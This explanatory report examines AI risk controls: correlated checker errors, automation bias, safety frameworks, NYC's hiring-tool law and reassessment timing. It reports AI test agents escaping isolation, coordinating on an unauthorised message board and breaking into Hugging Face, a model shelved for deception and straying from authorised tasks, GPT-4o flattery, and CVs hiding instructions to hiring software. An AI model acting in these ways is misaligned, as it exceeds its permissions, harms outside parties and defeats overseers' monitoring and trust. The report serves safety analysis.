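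Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one in ten cases if they always failed together. They compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven general ways in which such techniques could fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, to varying degrees. Their analysis was theoretical, so it gives no rate of joint failure.

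They also argue that research should often favour a technique that fails differently from existing ones over one that fails less often. Suppose a company's filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. Adding a second filter that misses only 5% would bring the combined rate down to 5% if the first filter misses all of those requests too. Adding a cruder filter that misses 20%, independently of the first, would bring the combined rate down to 2%.

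### How often separate checkers make the same mistake

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. In 1984 the researchers ran a million test cases on every version.

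Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right results in more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that people find the same parts of a problem difficult and make the same mistakes there, even when they work separately.

AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*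 (2025) found the same trend, so using better models as checkers may add less protection than their individual scores suggest.

For two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂, the rate at which both make the same error is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first part is what independence predicts, and the second is the addition from shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the example of checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. Together they miss 0.5% of cases if they are independent, and up to 5% if the better checker has no errors of its own. With a correlation of 0.36, the figure is about 2.9%, and with 0.26 about 2.2%.

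Those two correlations come from their experiments, which used simple classifiers to label statements true or false based on the internal activity of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models' classifiers labelled true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another type of classifier. A company choosing a second checker should therefore consider the checker's accuracy as well as who made it.

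Normally a company needs to know the right answers to count the errors that models share. Gorbett and colleagues found a method that partly avoids this need. They showed models pairs of contradictory statements, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum count, because it misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

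Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. People also disagreed about some of these sentences, but Kohli attributes only about 7% of the panel's overall shortfall to the difficulty of the items.

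In a set of safety layers, unlike a panel that votes, any one layer can block a request. Adding a layer cannot let more dangerous requests through, as long as it does not weaken the others, but it does add false alarms. If three independent layers each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, together they flag about 3%, or about 30,000 a day for a service that handles a million. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to dismiss real ones.

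Shared errors can also weaken protection outside the company. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can normally apply to another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each ranked the same applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them at random (0.75²⁰). Some of them were presumably a poor match for the job, but applying elsewhere still offers less protection against a wrongful rejection when employers all use similar software.

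### Human review as a control

Companies often rely on a person to check what an AI system produces. A person may well make different mistakes from a machine, but only if she forms her own opinion. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence, or one's own judgement, contradicts it.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. If these radiologists had been the control against the system's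 errors, even the very experienced ones would have missed more than half of them.

The same paper mentions earlier work in which wrong prompts from detection software made readers miss cancers they had found without the software. A reviewer given wrong prompts adds less protection than her unaided skill would suggest.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate. They gave up a correct judgement for a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not make this more frequent but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public and found automation bias in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. Both groups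 more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice.

The 7% pathology figure is not directly comparable with the radiologists' results because it counts all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. The rate among wrong suggestions must have been higher. The order may also matter, since the pathology experts made their own estimates before they saw the AI's, while the radiologists did not commit to a judgement first. This suggests that a company should ask reviewers to record a judgement before seeing the AI's, although the studies differ in too many ways to prove that the order made the difference.

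Motivation is another possible explanation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their real jobs. This is only limited reassurance, because the radiologists were also professionals reading the kind of images they read at work.

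Small obstacles can make a reviewer less effective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort. If the recruiter can confirm a rejection with one click but has to write a paragraph to overturn one, she will probably overturn fewer.

An employer can test its own reviewers instead of relying on studies of radiologists. It could take 50 applications that it knows the tool wrongly rejected and mix them into a recruiter's usual pile. If the recruiter spots 30, the control catches about 60% of these errors in practice. The test has to use realistic errors and continue after the first month, because a reviewer who has seen the tool get hundreds of cases right may gradually stop checking.

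### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI already had controls that might have stopped the models, but had not applied those controls to the test.

When customers use OpenAI's models, filters block dangerous cybersecurity tasks, the model has standing instructions to stay within its task, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), neither these protections nor the company's monitoring of models' written reasoning covered the environment where the test ran, although the monitoring already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that models under evaluation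 ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default.

Some of the gaps were deliberate, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well a model can hack, which the test was meant to measure. But this reason does not apply to a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm.

The missing layers might have failed independently in ordinary use, but here they were all absent because OpenAI treated internal tests differently from products. Calculating the combined miss rate of the production controls would not have helped the company estimate the risk of a test that ran without them.

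OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also describes several earlier warnings.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the test and the message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
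| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service, and responders found that agents had compromised it | Staff took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A further alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI learned of it about a week late (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed an attack by an unknown intruder.

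Detection worked at least partly on 27 June, but the alert did not lead anyone to stop the test. In early July, staff repaired the damaged service without recognising that agents were coordinating, so they fixed a security fault but restarted the activity that had caused it. OpenAI says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several specialist teams. It acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

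OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It has added separate layers of isolation, so one compromised service should no longer be enough to give a model internet access.

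The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change to the response, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. If the rule had existed on 27 June and the alert had counted as severe, responders could not have dismissed it as false, since they had already traced it to real activity. But the agents in this incident worked quickly, and Forlini reports that 1,200 of them exchanged about 70,000 messages. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than 190 hours to read them all. OpenAI therefore has to use AI to monitor AI, and says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe cases.

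OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It also found that ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test. These results suggest that existing controls would have helped a great deal. However, OpenAI had used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitoring, so the estimate does not show how well the monitoring would catch a different kind of failure.

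The account of the warnings also comes from OpenAI alone. METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that investigated the models' behaviour, concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the earlier events in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

### Whether better controls can prevent every accident

The incident could mean that OpenAI made avoidable mistakes, or that organisations running such systems will always make some mistake of this kind. Researchers who study accidents in other industries have argued over the same question since the 1980s.

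In his book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow blamed accidents on complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex if its parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled if one failure quickly leads to the next, leaving little time to step in. PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary for people who work on patient safety, explains that Perrow expected a major accident to become more likely over time in systems with both features, whatever people did to increase safety.

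Extra controls can add to the problem, because each is another part that can fail or interact with the rest of the system. Knight and Leveson similarly argue that adding backup hardware components can make a whole system less reliable.

According to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied how some organisations run dangerous systems with very few errors. They called these high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists practices such as constant vigilance and training, learning from near misses, and imagining how things could go wrong. On this view, an organisation can run a hazardous technology safely for a long time if it treats small anomalies as possible signs of a larger failure.

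Each theory has a weakness as a guide to evidence. Perrow's is hard to refute because a long period without an accident may only mean that the accident is still to come. Research on reliable organisations began with places that already had good records, and some of them may have been lucky. *High reliability organizations* leaves open whether the ideal exists or is "more chimera than reality".

Good practice can help even if an accident will happen eventually. If the chance of a major accident is 5% a year, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 64%. If better practices reduce the yearly chance to 0.5%, the 20-year chance falls to about 10%. The disagreement is over whether any organisation can achieve and maintain such a reduction in a complex, tightly coupled system.

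Engineers can also try to design safety into a system from the start. *Safety-III* contrasts this approach, systems engineering, with research on high-reliability organisations. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces some military accidents to the way armed forces buy and develop their software, so the cause may be in place long before any operator has a chance to be vigilant.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy apply Perrow's theory to AI and argue that AI systems are already highly complex and becoming more so. The theory predicts that serious accidents will continue even at careful developers and will often involve combinations of faults that no test had covered. It implies that developers should build slower systems with fewer connections, and give up those whose accidents nobody could tolerate. Research on high-reliability organisations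 predicts large differences between developers, with fewer accidents at companies where staff report odd behaviour early and can stop a run without fear of blame.

The July incident fits both. Agents with separate tasks influenced each other in ways OpenAI had not planned for, much as Perrow would expect. But staff had noticed the behaviour weeks earlier, and an organisation that took near misses seriously might have stopped it. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Sabin (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing. Similar failures at three companies could mean the technology is inherently prone to accidents, or that the whole industry had the same weak practices.

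Better practice could clearly have reduced the risk in this case. It is less certain that AI developers can become as reliable as the organisations in the original research, because vigilance works best when staff know what normal behaviour looks like, and each new model can behave differently from the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

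Some precautions make sense under either theory. Heidy Khlaaf, who has audited systems in nuclear power plants, told Booth that these plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet, whereas OpenAI's test environment had kept a connection to a service for downloading software. Cutting that connection makes tests slower and less convenient, but it loosens the coupling that worried Perrow and doesn't depend on someone reading an alert correctly at the weekend.

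## Whether the written framework is followed

Even an adequate control does nothing unless staff apply it. But when people complain that a company ignored its framework, they may mean that the framework had no rule for the situation, that its rule was too vague to break, or that staff broke a clear rule.

Suppose the employer with the hiring tool discovers that a recruiter left some rejected applications unread. If the framework never told her to reread them, somebody has to write that rule. If it told her to reread rejections "where appropriate", she can reply that she judged it inappropriate, and the employer needs to specify which files must be reread, by when and by whom. If it required a second reading within five days of every rejection with a career gap, and the log records no reading for 60 of 300 such files, she broke a clear rule. Better wording won't fix that, so the employer has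 to find out whether she lacked time, had never heard of the rule, or had a manager who wanted the job filled quickly.

A commitment is clear enough if two outsiders who knew all the facts would agree on whether the company had kept it. Many commitments in frontier safety frameworks fail this test.

### Promises too vague to break

Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they scored use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It would keep this promise whether or not it shut the system down.

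Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and some of their wording became looser.

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| Google DeepMind | Its safety case (a reasoned argument that a system's risk is acceptable) "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Named three internal councils that oversee the framework | "appropriate governance function" |

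xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds. According to Stelling and colleagues, its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and the final version of August 2025 had no such thresholds. That does not prove a motive. A company can loosen its public wording while keeping or even tightening its internal practice, but neither company published reasons that would let outsiders tell the difference. Anthropic did publish its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally, so critics at least had an argument to answer.

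Some flexibility is sensible. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue that rules about general processes may last longer than rules about a particular technology. They point out that drafting of the EU AI Act began before generative AI became prominent. Most of them worked at Google, and they draw on professional experience rather than data about outcomes, but their point is fair. A developer that promised in 2023 to use a specific test might now be running one that every model passes.

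A company can leave its evaluation method open and still commit itself on other matters, such as timing. Naver promises in its framework to carry out an evaluation every three months, or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it kept to this schedule, whichever tests it used.

Under OpenAI's framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders can decide without the group. They could therefore overrule their safety advisers and still be following the framework, although the board can reverse the decision.

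AI companies sometimes break clear commitments. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, a published account of a model's abilities and test results, although the company's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Outsiders could notice this because the missing document should have been public. Most rules in a framework concern internal work, where outsiders would not notice a lapse.

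### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how hard it can be to tell whether anyone is following a rule, even one that requires publication. It is a law, not a company's own framework, but employers have to build its requirements into their procedures. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023, summarises those requirements in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. An employer may not use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

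The auditor, who must be independent, calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group. This is the group's selection rate, meaning the share of its members that the tool selects, divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. If the hiring tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US regulators use, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

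Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. According to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, under the department's guidance, employers need not act on audit results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other anti-discrimination laws would still apply. Illinois closed a similar gap by prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions from January 2026, as a legal note from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes.

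In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and searched for the required documents from 391 employers, about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Those figures do not show mass disobedience, because an employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have concluded that its tool is not covered by the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have hidden the report deep in its website, or have done the audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law.

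The compliance rate depends on the share of employers that the law covers, which nobody knows. If the law covered 5% of the 391 employers, or about 20, the 18 published audits would mean that roughly 90% had complied. If it covered half, the rate would be about 9%.

### How employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it will "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other single factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached another way. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that companies are left to judge for themselves whether they meet this definition.

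Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and education 30% each, so the law covers it. The second gives the score 30%, experience 40% and education 30%, so the law does not cover it as long as the score never overrules the other factors. Applicants cannot see these weights, and recruiters may not follow them. For example, a recruiter with 300 applications may interview the 20 applicants with the highest scores.

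Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. A published audit that shows a low ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case, though this risk is smaller for employers with good results.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% were above 0.8. The tools may treat the groups similarly, but the results may also look favourable partly because the sample leaves out every employer that kept its audit private.

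Missing data can also make a tool look fairer than it is. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 bias audits they could find up to early November 2024. They concluded that many of the tools could fall below the four-fifths mark if the audits counted applicants who had not given their sex or ethnicity. Suppose the example above had another 400 applicants who did not state their sex, all of them women, and the tool advanced 100 of them. The women's selection rate would be 520 / 1,400, or 37%, and their ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.74. This is an extreme case, but a reader could not rule it out from the published ratio.

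Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Their search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address, so nobody could tell whether a tool had improved unless someone had saved the old one.

### How the city enforced the law

Enforcement depended mainly on complaints. In June 2025 testimony, DCWP told the city council that it had received few complaints about the law and was taking an "education-first approach". The small number of complaints might mean that employers were complying, or that applicants did not know that software had rejected them or that the law covered it.

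The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The local news site Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints about such tools in the period. If three quarters of real complaints had also failed to reach the department, only about eight people would have tried to complain in two years. The faulty helpline therefore explains little of the low number of complaints, and better call routing alone will not raise it much.

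The Comptroller's auditors also repeated the department's review of 32 published bias audits. The department had identified one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Some of these might not stand up in a legal dispute, but even if half were mistaken, the department would have missed most of the rest. The department had a formal workbook setting out its procedure for such reviews and access to the city's technology office, but it used neither.

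The department accepted most of the recommendations, including staff training, written procedures for complaints, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, reports that the department has since gained a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement who has made algorithmic decisions an early focus. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

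These steps make the department more likely to catch an employer that publishes a defective audit. But they leave in place the definition that lets employers put themselves outside the law, so the department will still have to investigate companies that have published nothing. The city has a similar problem with its own agencies. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that some of the city's risk assessments were voluntary, and that the city relied on agencies to report which AI tools they used.

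### Who can check a company from inside

Internal auditors are employees who check whether other departments follow the rules, and they normally report to the board instead of to the managers they check. They can see logs, emails and rejected drafts that outsiders would not know to ask for. Seven of the twelve developers in Stelling and colleagues' study scored 0% for involving internal audit: OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere. Microsoft scored highest, with 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit. A score of 0% means that a framework gives internal auditors no stated role. They may still check whether it is followed, since large companies such as Amazon have internal auditors anyway.

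Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 involves an outside auditor, whom the company usually chooses and pays. The auditor looks for evidence that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility, keeps records and reviews the results. The standard does not set a maximum number of wrongful rejections, so an employer could earn a certificate whether it tolerated 30 a year or 300, provided it documented everything properly. A certificate also covers only the activities named in its scope, so one for a customer-service chatbot would not cover the hiring tool.

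Auditors check samples, which reveal common lapses much better than rare ones. If recruiters had skipped the second reading for 20% of files, an auditor who drew ten files at random would have an 89% chance of finding at least one lapse (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If they had skipped it for 2%, the chance would be only 18%. That may be good enough for ordinary hiring errors, but it is poor protection if a single lapse could cause a disaster.

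Some developers promise outside reviews of their frameworks. G42 commits to one every year. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic promised a review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer with that scope could confirm that the right people had signed the report on a model's dangers without checking whether the report was accurate.

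### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In October and November 2026, two developers gave outsiders much closer access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff members would have access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

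OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements go further than anything in the twelve frameworks, none of which promised to let outside evaluators publish without interference. An evaluator who works inside the company can see whether staff follow a rule day to day, which is not possible for one who only receives a model for two weeks. The power to redact is reasonable where a report would help an attacker, though readers cannot judge whether a deletion was necessary. Delays can also matter a great deal, because a report that appears six weeks after a release cannot inform the decision to release that model, though it may help with the next one.

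Unlike bank examiners, whom banks must admit by law and cannot dismiss, these evaluators are present because the companies agreed to have them. A company that dislikes a report could decline to renew the arrangement. METR works with both developers, so it can compare them, but a danger its staff overlook could go unnoticed at both.

Outsiders also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026), the company accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he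 had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public record does not show which account is right. Either way, colleagues may now hesitate to share concerns, as the three researchers say they fear. Stelling and colleagues had given OpenAI only 25% for encouraging staff to speak up, because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without promising to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic, which offered anonymous reporting and committed to such protection, scored 90%. Such a promise would not have prevented the dispute, but it would have given both sides a clearer rule to cite.

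### Whether a framework changes decisions

Companies can follow every rule and still cause as much harm as before if the rules only produce paperwork. Better evidence that a framework has an effect comes from cases in which it makes a company give up something valuable.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. After the GPT-4o update of 2025, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it did so here at a time of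 intense competition. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a product, but weaker evidence that stopping it prevented harm. Nobody knows what the model would have done in use. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, since a model that strays from its task is a worse product. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the delay was short. As Allison-Hope and colleagues point out, holding back a system does not necessarily lead to better outcomes if another company fills the gap.

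According to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), Local Law 144 also led some employers to avoid automated tools altogether, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the tools. No law requires employers to measure the bias of human recruiters, so an employer could have replaced a biased program with a more biased recruiter without anyone finding out.

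### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have measured the effect of management standards on workplace injuries, which companies must count. The main difficulty in measuring this effect is that careful companies are more likely to seek certification.

Suppose one group of factories had 4.0 injuries a year per 100 workers before being certified and 3.0 afterward, while the rate at uncertified factories fell from 5.0 to 4.8 over the same period. The certified factories' rate fell by 1.0 and the others' by 0.2, so the better estimate of the benefit is 0.8. Comparing only the later rates would suggest a benefit of 1.8, more than twice as much, because the certified factories already had fewer injuries before they joined.

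Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, made this kind of comparison for OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard to which companies could be certified, much as they now can be to ISO/IEC 42001. They found that safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification, and that after certification, workplaces had about 20% fewer injuries and illnesses than similar workplaces without it.

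The benefit seems smaller when a standard has a different purpose. ISO 9001 certifies how a company manages quality. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), Levine and Toffel compared nearly 1,000 companies in California and found that injury rates fell slightly among those that adopted it, but the total cost of injuries did not. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management in general, so its effect on any one harm could be closer to this weaker result than to the 20%.

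The evidence for outside inspection is stronger, because California randomly chose some workplaces for safety inspections. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) found that injuries at inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% and their cost by 26%, compared with similar eligible workplaces that the state did not inspect. Careful companies could not volunteer for these inspections, so the inspections probably caused the difference. The inspectors could issue fines, unlike a certification auditor or METR.

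Written procedures can also work in one place and fail in another. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals around the world, and deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists and found that deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The Ontario hospitals started with a lower death rate and so had less room to improve, and the earlier study had no separate comparison group. Another likely reason for the different results is that some surgical teams ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was supposed to prompt.

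### How far the comparison carries to AI

Some AI harms, like factory injuries, are frequent, visible and mostly of familiar kinds. Researchers could compare wrongful rejections of job applicants before and after employers adopted a framework, if employers kept the data and let researchers see it. New York's law does not yet make this possible. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody can tell from the results published under the law whether it has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor. Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting audits in one place, using a standard format and keeping old audits permanently, which would at least let researchers follow the same tool from year to year.

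There seems to be no study of AI frameworks comparable to the one on OHSAS 18001. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies would become safer by copying each other's best commitments, which assumes that better frameworks go with lower risk. The injury studies make this assumption more plausible for routine harms, especially where somebody with real powers inspects the company.

Even good records might not show whether a framework reduces rare and severe harms. Suppose twelve developers each have a 10% chance a year of a serious incident, and a framework reduces that chance to 8%. If half of them adopt it, researchers would expect about five incidents in ten years among the adopters and about six among the rest. Chance alone could easily produce or reverse that difference.

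## When the technology changes after the assessment

Staff can follow every rule and still leave a risk uncontrolled, because a risk assessment describes one system, in one use, at one time. Several things can change afterwards:

- The model. A supplier may replace it or train it further, sometimes without telling customers.
- The tools and data it can reach. Software that could only read CVs may later gain access to the company's email.
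- The users. A firm may introduce the tool in a new country, much as Epic's sepsis model went into hospitals unlike those where Epic had tested it.
- The attackers. They learn new tricks and share them.
- The systems around it. Applicants may start using AI agents that apply for hundreds of jobs a day.

The risk can change even if the model stays the same. Suppose the employer with the hiring tool receives 20,000 applications a year, 1 applicant in 10,000 hides instructions to the software in a CV, and the trick works half the time. The employer then makes one manipulated decision a year. If a popular video explains the trick and 2% of applicants try it, the number rises to 200 a year. If the employer tested the software again, the trick would still work half the time, and only the estimate of how many applicants try it would be out of date. Stelling and colleagues note that new methods of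 attack can require new controls even when a model's abilities stay constant.

### How old the latest assessment is

If a company reviews a system once a year, its latest assessment is six months old on average and a year old just before the next review. If each review takes two months to complete, those ages rise to eight and fourteen months, counted from the start of the review.

A year between assessments was a long time in 2026. Suppose an employer assessed a hiring agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 in February and planned to reassess it a year later. By the end of November, Anthropic alone had since released Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Even if the employer kept the old model, applicants and attackers could use the new ones.

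Some developers review more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report can describe Anthropic's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic used the full six months and the full 30 days, the latest description would be about four months old on average and seven months old just before the next report.

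Other organisations may find it harder to keep up. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of an expert panel doubted that organisations were expanding their risk management enough, partly because the technology was changing so quickly. The panel was small and selected, and its views date from around 2024, but the pace of change has hardly slowed since.

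### What can trigger a new assessment

The simplest trigger for reassessment is a fixed date. Microsoft commits to re-evaluating its most capable models at least every six months to catch gains from further training and new tools, according to Stelling and colleagues. Outsiders can easily check whether a company kept to a published schedule, but under a schedule alone, a change that happens the week after a review isn't assessed until the next one.

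Shortening the interval can also make the tests less thorough. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that it finished one round three days late. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the short deadline encouraged rushed work. That reason is plausible, since hurried testers may fail to bring out what a model can do, but the company also relaxed a deadline that it had missed.

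A company can instead reassess whenever it releases a new version. This catches changes to the model but misses new tools, new groups of users and new ways of using it. Someone also has to decide which changes are large enough to count. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model overly flattering, but a rule that covered only new models would not have required a reassessment.
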